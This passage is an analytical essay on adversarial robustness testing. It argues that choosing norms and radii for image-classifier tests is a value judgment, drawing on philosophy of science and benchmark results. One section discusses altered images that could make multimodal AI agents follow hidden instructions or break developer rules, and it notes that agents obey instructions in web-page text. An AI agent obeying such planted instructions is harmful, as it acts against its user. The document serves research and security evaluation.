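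Their other cases help to explain why. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, and the first ones stop large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The sender may not know that a model was involved, and gets neither a gradient nor a prompt verdict to learn from. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, which leaves out the time the attacker spends.

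Researchers seldom account for the time an attacker spends. Apruzzese and colleagues identified 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 that the four leading security conferences published between 2019 and 2021. Three of the 88 stated a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

This evidence has gaps. The experts saw pages the detector was uncertain about, so they might never have seen a page that fooled it completely. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for forensic methods that could determine whether they are.

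Whether attackers keep their changes small is a separate question from whether they use gradients. The appendix to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, instead of computing where to make them. That attacker could search inside a norm ball or ignore it.

Phishing provides evidence on perturbation size, because a phishing page has to get past the detector and then deceive a person. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) drew on 100 real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector with tactics such as blurred logos and background patterns. One group of 235 people saw ordinary phishing pages and another group of 235 saw phishing pages that evade detectors, with legitimate pages mixed into both sets. People recognised 51% of the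 ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the real evasive ones.

The phishers had accepted changes that made people more suspicious. This was sensible, because a page that gets past the filter and deceives 37% of its visitors is more useful to them than one that would deceive 49% but gets blocked. Yuan and colleagues also made evasive pages of their own. People caught 85% of those with added typing errors, but they were no better at spotting pages with a new background image than at spotting ordinary phishing. Typing errors change far fewer pixels than a new background does, so the smaller change made people more suspicious. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people going about their day would probably catch less.

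A newer and larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested detectors on 451,514 phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. Even after retraining with up-to-date logos, six detectors missed on average about a third of the pages that imitated brands they had learned. Some attackers had removed the logo or the login form, or changed a logo's colours. One had written Facebook's lower-case name in capitals. Others had imitated legitimate logos closely enough for the detector to confuse them. This is closer to what robustness researchers study, although a phisher can redraw a logo without computing anything.

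Ji and colleagues also added small computed changes to logos. These defeated logo-based detectors, and changes made for one detector often worked on others. Attackers have had little need for such changes, though, because deleting the logo also works. A defender who protected only against small changes would not stop the methods attackers use now.

Catalogues of "real-world" attacks on machine learning are weaker evidence against this picture than they seem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, mainly from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026),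 a paper on systems that detect intruders on computer networks, repeated the claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it added no new search.

### Pictures aimed at AI agents

All these cases involve classifiers. Multimodal models accept pictures together with text, and some work as agents that open web pages, read messages or buy things for a user. Someone could alter a picture so that an agent follows hidden instructions while a person viewing it notices nothing. Whether this attack is the case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find depends on who supplies the picture.

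In the first case, the user is the attacker and wants a chatbot to break its developer's rules. The user can send any picture, even one that looks like static. Nobody else sees it before the model answers, so the user doesn't have to hide that it was altered. The developer might screen incoming pictures or review conversations later, but neither check compares the picture with an original, so at most it has to look ordinary. A test that limited this user to changes of 8/255 around a harmless photograph would understate what the user can do.

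A stranger who plants a picture where someone else's agent will find it has more reason to hide the change. The agent's user may glance at the web page while the agent works, and may learn only later what the agent did. An invisible change is worth making only in this narrow situation, where a person sees the input but does not check the answer. The stranger also controls the image file directly, so unless the website resizes or compresses the picture, the stranger can make any small change that the standard rules allow. This attacker can therefore exploit a failure inside the norm ball.

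The standard rules still fit this attacker only in part. The stranger chooses the picture and usually wants the agent to do one particular thing, so an arbitrary error would be of little use. The user has never seen the unaltered version, so a strange texture or a decorative border could pass as part of the design. In the 2018 classification, such a picture only has to be non-suspicious. It would have to be indistinguishable from the original if somebody knew the original well, as when the stranger replaces a product photograph on a page that the shop's owner checks.

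Easier methods matter here as much as they do at the intersection. If an agent obeys instructions that it reads in the text of a web page, an attacker can write them there instead of altering a picture. Altered pictures become more attractive as developers close off that route, so the case for studying them may grow stronger even if nobody uses them today. The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence either way, because Apruzzese and colleagues searched in 2022, before such agents were in wide use. Hidden changes will also be hard for future investigators to confirm. They would have an agent that did something odd and a picture that looks normal, and unless someone had kept the exact file, a screenshot or compressed copy might no longer contain the change.

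## The case that choosing a norm and a radius is a value judgment

Nobody has found attackers who must keep their changes below a known size, so testers can't copy the norm and radius from a real limit and have to choose them some other way. Some researchers who work with norm balls admit that the choice is partly arbitrary. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, call both the norm and the radius "somewhat arbitrary choices". *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the L-infinity norm reasonable but arbitrary.

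The argument is that the norm and the radius affect which mistakes a model makes and who suffers from them, so choosing them means weighing harms to different people. This claim is stronger than saying the choice is arbitrary, because an arbitrary choice need not be a value judgment. A country must choose which side of the road to drive on, for example, but either side will do. Philosophers of science made an older version of the argument about drugs, vaccines and toxic chemicals. The two robustness papers go no further than calling the choice "arbitrary", and none of these works applies the philosophers' argument to norm balls, so that step is an inference.

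### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of poison should demand more certainty than someone testing whether a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's statement that the usual significance levels, such as 5% and 1%, became established in practice "without any rigid theoretical justification".

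Rudner thinks some easier arguments for the same conclusion are too weak. Scientists choose which problems to study, and their personal tastes affect their work, but a critic can reply that the choice of problem comes before the research and that personal tastes spoil it. Rudner's own argument concerns a step within the research itself.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the idea from the final verdict to choosing methods, recording data and interpreting results. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A lenient significance level produces more false alarms and may lead to needlessly strict regulation, which costs industry money. A strict level causes more real effects to be missed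 and may leave the public exposed. A larger experiment would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Norm-bounded testing depends on the hypothesis that every picture within the radius still deserves the original label. A tester who chooses a radius accepts this hypothesis for a whole set of pictures, almost none of which anyone has seen.

### Two ways for a radius to be wrong

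Suppose a tumour appears on a greyscale scan as a patch six brightness steps darker than the tissue around it. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the ball around the scan includes a healthy version without the patch, and the ball around the healthy version includes the original scan. A model that is perfectly robust on both scans would have to give the same picture two different answers. A developer who trains for robustness at this radius therefore pushes the model to ignore the tumour.

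A radius of 2/255 avoids that conflict. But nobody has then tested whether the model's answer stays the same when an ageing scanner shifts every pixel by 4/255. A radius that is too large harms patients with faint tumours, while one that is too small harms patients scanned on poorly calibrated machines or whose scans someone has tampered with.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways a radius can be wrong. Each picture has a smallest change that gives it a new correct label. If the radius is smaller than that change, harmless changes outside the ball may still fool the model. If the radius is larger, the ball contains pictures that deserve a different label, and a robust model gets them wrong. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, people agreed on a new label for 21% of the digits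 after automatically generated changes at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, and for 37% at 0.4.

A better distance measure would reduce both errors, as a larger experiment would in Douglas's case. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always places pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, and anyone who had a perfect classifier would no longer need the norm ball. So in practice someone has to decide how much of one error to accept to avoid the other, and evidence about the pictures can't settle that alone.

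### What the norm treats as small

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used L-infinity for a technical reason. An ordinary image file rounds brightness to one of 256 steps, so a change smaller than one step should not affect what the picture shows. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes this reasoning and identifies the main difficulty as finding a norm and a limit that keep every picture in its original class. The rounding argument supports a radius of about 1/255 but not 8/255.

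In a lung scan, the choice of norm determines which patients' disease counts as a small change to the image. A faint haze across the whole lung is small under L-infinity and very large under L0, while a few bright specks are small under L0 and large under L-infinity. A developer who trains a model to ignore small L-infinity changes therefore puts patients with faint, widespread disease at more risk, and one who trains it to ignore small L0 changes puts patients whose disease shows up as specks at more risk.

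Road signs raise the same difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A similar change to a small picture of a speed-limit sign could turn 30 into 50, and an L0 rule that allowed it would require the car to read both signs as 30. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 avoids that mistake but does not cover stickers, so it suits a company whose users upload image files better than it suits pedestrians at a junction where someone has put a sticker on the sign. The alternative is to start with the changes that worry the people affected and then look for a measure that fits them, even if it is not an Lp norm.

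### Where the attacker starts

As Gilmer and colleagues point out, robust accuracy is an average over random test pictures, not a worst-case guarantee. If 2% of the test scans show a rare tumour, a model that an attacker can fool on every one of them loses only two percentage points. The average favours patients with common conditions and those who resemble the patients in the test set. A tester could instead report a separate score for each condition, or let the attacker choose the starting picture. For road signs, the attacker would then start with the sign the model is most likely to misread. Gilmer and colleagues recommend something similar for filters that block objectionable images, where an attacker can start from any such image.

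### Who decides the label

Copying the original label across the ball gives the final word to whoever labelled the unaltered picture.

Douglas's account of the rat study shows how much can depend on the labeller. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the 1990 review, in which seven pathologists could not readily agree and settled doubtful slides by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules. A pathologist who is more willing to call doubtful slides cancerous will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. The pathologists couldn't avoid this trade-off by working blind, because signs of poisoning in the liver revealed which rats had received the higher doses.

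Asking people to relabel the altered pictures replaces one decision with another, because someone must choose the judges and how many of them must agree. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of their human judges agreed on the new one. Requiring 90% could only have lowered the count, which would have made a large radius look safer. A hospital might prefer to ask several radiologists and set aside the scans on which they disagree, or to use biopsy results where it has them. For a road sign, the relevant judge may be a driver who sees it for a second rather than a person studying it on a screen.

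### Giving every error the same weight

Suppose two models each classify 100 attacked scans. The first misses two tumours and raises ten false alarms, for a robust accuracy of 88%. The second misses six tumours and raises two false alarms, for 92%, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard. But if missing a tumour is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the first model does less harm. Robust accuracy counts both errors equally, and therefore favours healthy patients, who avoid unnecessary biopsies, over patients with tumours.

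Gilmer and colleagues ask developers of defences to state the weights they attach to different errors. They give the example of spam filters, whose designers already treat losing an important email to the spam folder as worse than letting a spam message through. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (2020) proposes another alternative, based on the definition of risk in statistical decision theory. The tester assigns a loss to each outcome and calculates the expected loss, rather than asking how small a change can cause an error. A car maker could then assign a much larger loss to reading a stop sign as a speed limit than to braking needlessly at a speed-limit sign. Someone still has to choose the losses, but they would be written down where others could dispute them.

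### Whether to assume the worst, and about whom

Training against the worst change in the ball resembles the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option whose greatest risk is smallest. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls this rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because it treats nature as an opponent who knows what the experimenter fears. This criticism has less force when a real person wants the model to fail, but it still applies to the assumption that such a person is always present.

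*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that safety depends on whether an attack is likely enough where the model is used, not on whether one is possible. People's judgments aren't robust to every possible attack either. A developer might protect a model as well by limiting who can send it inputs as by making it robust. A hospital that keeps its scans on a closed network might therefore reasonably give up robustness for better accuracy on ordinary scans, while a public website might not.

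The word "attacker" also implies a judgment. When a woman alters her own photograph so that a face-recognition system can't identify her, robust accuracy counts her success as the model's error. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers rarely consider such cases. The study covered 91 papers on attacks and defences from NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference that required each paper to state its wider impact. Of the 88 papers with a statement, 62 treated robustness as good in itself, 11 did not, and 15 gave too little information to judge. Thirty-eight statements described attackers as bad and defenders as good, and eight rejected that view.

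These figures are weaker evidence about researchers' beliefs than they look. Fifty-eight of the statements mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans, so many of the researchers may have given the question little thought. Albert and colleagues also classified the statements themselves and openly favour using attacks to resist harmful systems, though at least two of them read each paper. Their study supports the point that many researchers treat robustness as desirable without asking what the system is for, but it does not examine norms or radii. Albert and colleagues connect this point to work by Dotan and Milli, who argue that machine learning's methods favour people with plenty of data and computing power.

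### Publishing the whole curve

Jeffrey agrees with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, but he rejects the premise that accepting hypotheses is a scientist's job. He argues that scientists should report probabilities instead. Suppose a test gives some probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child may need more certainty than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for some of them. If the scientist reports the probability, the physician and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough.

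The counterpart for norm balls is to publish accuracy at every radius, which Göpfert and colleagues call a robustness curve. A hospital could read the curve at 2/255 and a company that screens uploaded pictures could read it at 16/255, without the researcher choosing a radius for either. This is a good answer to the objection that testers impose their own radius on everyone else.

Plotting the curve still requires choosing a norm. For linear models, which add up weighted pixel values, Göpfert and colleagues prove that changing the norm only stretches or squeezes the curve along the radius axis, so the choice matters little more than a choice of units. For other models, the curve's shape can change. In one of their examples, the boundary between two classes is a parabola and every data point lies at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The error rate jumps from zero to 100% at a radius of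 1 under L2, but rises in several steps under L1 and L-infinity.

Anyone who cares about L2 changes needs an L2 curve, even if an L-infinity curve is published. At the same numerical radius, the L-infinity ball contains the L1 and L2 balls, so a model's robust accuracy under L1 or L2 is at least as high as under L-infinity. But this guarantee is very weak in practice. At a radius of 0.5, the grey square limits every CIFAR-10 model to a robust accuracy of 10% under L-infinity, whereas the models that Bunzel compared average about 76% under L2.

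Jeffrey noticed a similar gap in his own position. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to make the probability of a hypothesis a matter of pure logic, but his method required someone to choose the function that calculates it. In a footnote, Jeffrey reports that Carnap called this choice a practical decision. Similarly, a tester who draws robustness curves has to choose a norm. Publishing curves for several norms would reduce the problem, but the tester would still have to choose which norms, test images and labels to use.

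Critics also object to leaving the decision to the users. Rudner anticipated this proposal and argued that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept that kind of hypothesis either, but he admits that his view has difficulties that may be fatal to it. Douglas makes the more practical objection that scientists take many risks before they announce a result, and people who see only the result can't weigh them. A hospital that receives a robustness curve may not know that the developer copied the labels or that faint tumours were rare in the test set. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

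The curve also describes a finished model, whereas a developer who uses adversarial training has to set a radius, or a range of them, before training starts. A user can later choose which radius on the curve to look at, but that choice doesn't change the errors the model has learned to make.

### Convenience and harm

A researcher might accept all this and still deny making a moral judgment, because an L-infinity limit is easy to enforce and a shared radius lets laboratories compare results. Albert and colleagues distinguish values that concern knowledge, such as accuracy and mathematical elegance, from social, moral and political ones. Convenience and comparability serve the first kind. If "value judgment" covered every choice made for a reason, nearly all research would involve value judgments and the claim about norm balls would be trivial.

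Douglas grants part of this reply. She thinks scientists needn't consider moral values when a mistake would affect nothing outside the research, as with some work on beams of atoms, or when there is almost no chance of being wrong. The second exception covers radii so small that nobody doubts the label. Someone studying why networks fail on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, with no plan to deploy anything, can fairly say the number is only a convention.

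A researcher who follows convention still makes a value judgment when a mistake could foreseeably harm people. If a hospital buys a scanner because its model scored well at 8/255, the score supports a decision about patients, even if the researcher picked 8/255 only because earlier papers did. Douglas observes that significance levels also usually come from tradition or a software package. She doesn't claim that such conventions have worked badly, but argues that a deliberate choice would have to consider the consequences of error. Rudner goes further and says that scientists who make these judgments without noticing leave part of their method out of control.

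Public leaderboards fall between the digit study and the scanner, since their maintainers can't foresee every use of a score. Douglas would judge such cases one by one. The maintainers could easily warn that they didn't choose the radius with any application in mind, so that buyers would know the choice is still open.

Even if choosing a radius is a value judgment, a developer may not pick whatever radius makes a model look good. Douglas distinguishes weighing the consequences of a mistake, which she thinks scientists must do, from believing something because one wants it to be true. A hospital that chooses a small radius to avoid missing faint tumours is weighing consequences, while a vendor that chooses the same radius because its model fails at larger ones is closer to believing what it wants to be true.

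### What law and standards settle

Regulators could set the norm and radius themselves, but the European Union's AI Act (2024) leaves the choice to developers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Developers must also address, where appropriate, attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err. The article specifies no norm, radius or minimum score.

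The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers the use of formal methods (mathematical proofs) to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its stated scope is how to select, apply and manage those methods, and does not include how large a change a system must withstand.

The AI Act also relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to turn general duties into technical detail. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the duties it covers. A committee could put a radius into such a standard, and its members would then weigh the two errors. They would also face Jeffrey's problem of the physician and the vet, since the Act's high-risk category includes systems as different as exam-marking software and remote face recognition. Where no standard gives a figure, the company chooses the radius, and it gains from choosing one at which its own model passes.

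## How the standard norms and radii were chosen and how much results depend on them

The AI Act specifies no radius, and researchers had settled on their usual ones years before it passed. Tests of image classifiers commonly use L-infinity radii of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and L2 radii of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. Papers that use these radii rarely explain the choice.

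### Where the five settings came from

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained and tested networks at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They may not have been the first to use either number, but they invited other researchers to attack both networks in a public challenge, and anyone who wanted to refute their claims had to stay within those radii. They give no reason for the numbers. They justify the norm only by saying that the L-infinity ball had "recently been studied as a natural notion for adversarial perturbations", citing the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. The rounding argument in that paper supports a radius of only about 1/255.

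The 4/255 limit on ImageNet has no such clear origin. *Adversarial Frontiers* lists it as a standard reference value for AutoAttack, along with 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and the two L2 radii, without giving a reason.

The L2 radii have a partial explanation. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), which uses adversarially trained networks to generate pictures, calls 0.5 the "relatively standard benchmark" for CIFAR-10 without saying who set it. It chose its other radii roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of values in a picture, which keeps the typical change per value about the same. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the rule multiplies the radius by 7, giving 3.5. The paper used 3.5 for a reduced version of ImageNet and 3 for the full one. The ImageNet radius therefore depends on the CIFAR-10 radius,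 which nobody had justified, and on the assumption that the same change per value is equally small in pictures of any size.

The same paper says that its networks are not critically sensitive to these numbers, and a CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0 gave almost the same results as one trained at 0.5. This is some reason not to worry much about the choice, although the results were generated pictures, not accuracy under attack.

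Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks with a pixel norm. Of those 27, about 20% (roughly five papers) assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, about 50% (13 or 14) used it because other papers did, and the rest (about eight) gave no justification. In their own experiment, no pixel norm matched the changes that people notice. The survey is small and does not cover the choice of radius. Still, researchers copy highly cited papers, so later work is likely to use the same norms without justifying them either.

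Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, write that to the best of their knowledge nobody had given reasons for the usual radii. Of the 22 robustness papers they examined from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve reported results at only one radius. Five covered a wide range, but three of those studied randomized smoothing, which already produces a radius for each picture.

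Some papers do give a reason for their choice, but it can have more to do with measurement than with people or attackers. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) tested provably robust models at larger L2 radii than they were trained for, because researchers already had tight bounds on robust accuracy at the training radii. On CIFAR-10, the training radii were 0.1 under L2, a fifth of the usual radius, and 2/255 under L-infinity, a quarter of the usual radius.

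### What the numbers allow

Most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can raise a black pixel no higher than 0.3 and lower a white one no lower than 0.7. If a network first sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1, each black or white pixel returns to its original value, whatever the attacker did. Only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes, with original values between 0.2 and 0.8, can still cross the 0.5 threshold.

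Because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, a developer can undo most of an attack at 0.3 with one line of code that rounds each pixel at 0.5 and uses no information about digits. The same line would ruin a colour photograph, whose values are spread across the whole range. A high score at 0.3 on MNIST therefore partly reflects how black and white the pictures are. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 also lost accuracy sharply just beyond 0.3, although rounding at 0.5 protects a black or white pixel at any radius below 0.5. This suggests that training had fitted the network to the radius it was trained on.

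At a radius of 0.5, cutting no longer helps, because every value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey and the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square. This limits robust accuracy to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.35% on MNIST, where the most common digit, 1, makes up 1,135 of the 10,000 test images. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. That paper's evaluation relied on the one-step attack, which must have missed errors to give such a high figure.

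On CIFAR-10, the standard L-infinity setting allows changes with a much larger L2 length than the standard L2 setting does. The largest change within the L-infinity radius of 8/255 shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255. Its L2 length is 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, about 3.5 times the usual L2 radius of 0.5. On ImageNet, the largest change within an L-infinity radius of 4/255 has an L2 length of about 6.1, twice the usual L2 radius of 3.0.

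An L2 attacker with a radius of 0.5 can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what the L-infinity rule allows. If the attacker instead changed values by 8/255 each, it could change only 254 of them, about 8% of the image. Neither ball contains the other, so a model that passes one test may fail the other. The difference in size between the balls probably explains much of why the 2026 RobustBench averages were 76% under L2 and 53% under L-infinity, though the models differed too.

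### Checking a radius against the pictures

Risse and colleagues propose a check that needs no human judges. They measure the distance between the two closest pictures of different classes in a dataset, using about 10,000 pictures in each of the cases below. If a radius is large compared with that distance, a model cannot be robust on both of those pictures.

This conflict starts at half the distance between the two pictures, because the picture midway between them lies in both balls and the model can give it only one label. They place the start at the full distance. The last column shows the largest radius that avoids the conflict.

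| Dataset | Smallest L-infinity distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes) | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135, or about 34/255 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035, or about 9/255 |

A radius of 0.3 passes on MNIST, and 8/255 passes easily on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, 8/255 only just passes and 0.3 is far too large. Someone who used the CIFAR-10 radius for a road-sign reader would therefore be close to the limit, and couldn't tell this from the radius alone.

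A radius that passes this check may still be too large, because the check considers only pictures in the sample and an attacker can make others. On MNIST the check permits radii up to 0.44, but in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, human judges agreed on a new label for 21% of the digits that an automatic method had changed by at most 0.3.

### When the radius changes the order

If one model beat another at every radius, the choice of radius would affect the scores but not the ranking. Risse and colleagues tested whether this holds, using small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained in five ways. One method ("robust loss") minimises an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, and two others ("maximum margin") push the boundary between classes away from the training images. The table shows the share of images each network classified correctly under an L-infinity attack.

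| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Maximum margin for L1 and L-infinity together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four defences at 1/255 and last at 8/255. A paper that reported only one of these radii could have recommended or dismissed it, depending on the radius, and all three radii tested are common in the literature. However, the networks are weak, and the one that combines maximum margin with adversarial training was trained at 2/255, so 8/255 is well outside its training range.

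Risse and colleagues also prove that reversals can happen any number of times. For any two lists of radii with no radius in common, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every radius on the first list and the other is more robust at every radius on the second. The proof doesn't show how often such cases occur among real models, and the empirical evidence on that is mixed.

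*Adversarial Frontiers* examined 30 published defences, many of them much stronger than the networks in the table. When it recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten radii, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L-infinity. It recommends ranking models by the area under the whole robustness curve, which Göpfert and colleagues introduced to plot accuracy against radius.

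In the best-known setting, L-infinity at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, every model's rank is within two places of its rank on the whole curve. The ranks differ more under L2, where a model trained to resist L1 changes is 14th at the usual radius of 0.5 and third on the whole curve, because it loses accuracy more slowly as the radius grows.

Rankings can also exaggerate small differences. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, the top four models under L-infinity scored 53.9%, 53.8%, 53.0% and 51.3% at 4/255, so a single image separated first place from second. The leader at 4/255 drops to fourth when models are ranked on the whole curve, but a buyer who had chosen it would have lost little.

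Using the area under the curve doesn't remove the choice of radius either. *Adversarial Frontiers* continues the curve until every model fails on every picture and weights all radii equally, including those at which a person might no longer recognise the object. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also scores models by an area and describes the two ends of its range as "an experimental choice". *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) chooses two possible upper ends for CIFAR-10 by eye: 16/255, beyond which it considers a change visible, and 30/255, beyond which it considers the class lost. A model that does well at small radii will look better with the first end point than with the second.

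A larger radius also makes the score depend more on the tester's skill. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) ran several attacks on one CIFAR-10 network that was robust under L-infinity. At 2/255, robust accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% for all the attacks. At 10/255, it ranged from 59.8% under the weakest attack to 14.4% under the strongest, so two testers who used those attacks would disagree about whether the network was robust at all.

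### When the norm changes the order

Changing the norm can reverse a robustness ranking, even for very simple models. Suppose an image has two pixels. Model A uses only the first pixel, which is 0.3 above the threshold at which the model's answer changes. Model B uses the sum of the two pixels, which is 0.5 above its threshold. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any one pixel, the smallest change that reaches the threshold is 0.3 for A and 0.25 for B, so A is more robust. Under the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, it is 0.3 for A and about 0.35 for B, so B is more robust.

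To fool A, an attacker has to lower the first pixel by 0.3, which has size 0.3 under both L-infinity and L2. To fool B, the attacker can lower both pixels by 0.25. That change has size 0.25 under L-infinity, so A is more robust by that measure. Under L2 its size is the square root of 0.25² + 0.25², or about 0.35, so B is more robust. Changing a second pixel by the same amount as the first increases the size of the change under L2 but not under L-infinity, which puts models that combine evidence from many pixels at a disadvantage under L-infinity.

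Larger models show the same effect. In the whole-curve rankings of *Adversarial Frontiers*, the CIFAR-10 model that ranks first under L-infinity is 16th of 20 under L2, 14th under L1 and 13th under L0. The model that ranks first under L1 is 16th under L-infinity. Each was trained against the norm under which it ranks first. Which CIFAR-10 model is most robust therefore depends on the norm, and the difference is too large for sampling error to explain. The top L-infinity model keeps about 66% accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and about 9% at the usual L1 radius of 12.

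The choice of norm affects rankings less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Three ImageNet models stay in the top four under all four norms, and the top five are the same under L0, L1 and L2. Developers trained all ten ImageNet models against L-infinity changes, whereas the CIFAR-10 group includes models trained against each of the four norms. Much of the change in rankings on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from comparing models trained against different norms, in which case the choice of norm matters less to a buyer comparing models trained against the same one.

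All these rankings use norms that treat a picture as a list of pixel values. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) instead used a Fourier transform to rewrite each picture as a sum of wave patterns, and limited the largest change to any one wave. Leading CIFAR-10 defences from RobustBench had almost zero accuracy at 20/255 on this scale, a limit the paper describes as still perceptually small. Under this norm, models trained only to cope with corrupted pictures, such as noisy ones, did about as well as adversarially trained models.

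An L1 limit caps the total change to a picture but not how the attacker distributes it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a second cap on the change to any single value. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended network, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. The attacks spread the same total over more pixels. The exact shape of the ball hardly affects the conclusion for these networks, because they fail in almost any version of it. Results for adversarially trained networks varied more, and Shirian and colleagues found no single cap that suited every attack and model.

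### A better p

The usual norms are L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, but the p in Lp can be any number in between. In the earlier example of four grey pixels, the even brightening had size 0.4 under L1 and 0.2 under L2. With p = 1.5 its size is about 0.25, while the single bright dot has size 0.4 for every p except 0.

Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the value of p between 1 and 2 that best combined sparsity, with most of the change in few pixels, and smoothness, with neighbouring pixels changing by similar amounts. Researchers often link both properties to changes that people fail to notice. The study attacked nine networks on four datasets, using for each norm the radius at which accuracy fell to a third of its normal level, so that all the attacks were equally effective. It scored the changes on two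 measures of sparsity and three of smoothness, rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, and picked the p whose lowest score across the five measures was highest.

The values that gave the best trade-off usually fell between 1.3 and 1.5. For convolutional networks, the older design, they clustered around 1.3. For transformers, a newer design, they tended to be 1.4 to 1.5 and varied more; for one transformer, the best value rose from 1.3 to 1.7 after adversarial training. Eilers and colleagues conclude that the usual choices of 1 and 2 are generally suboptimal and that the best value depends on the model and the data.

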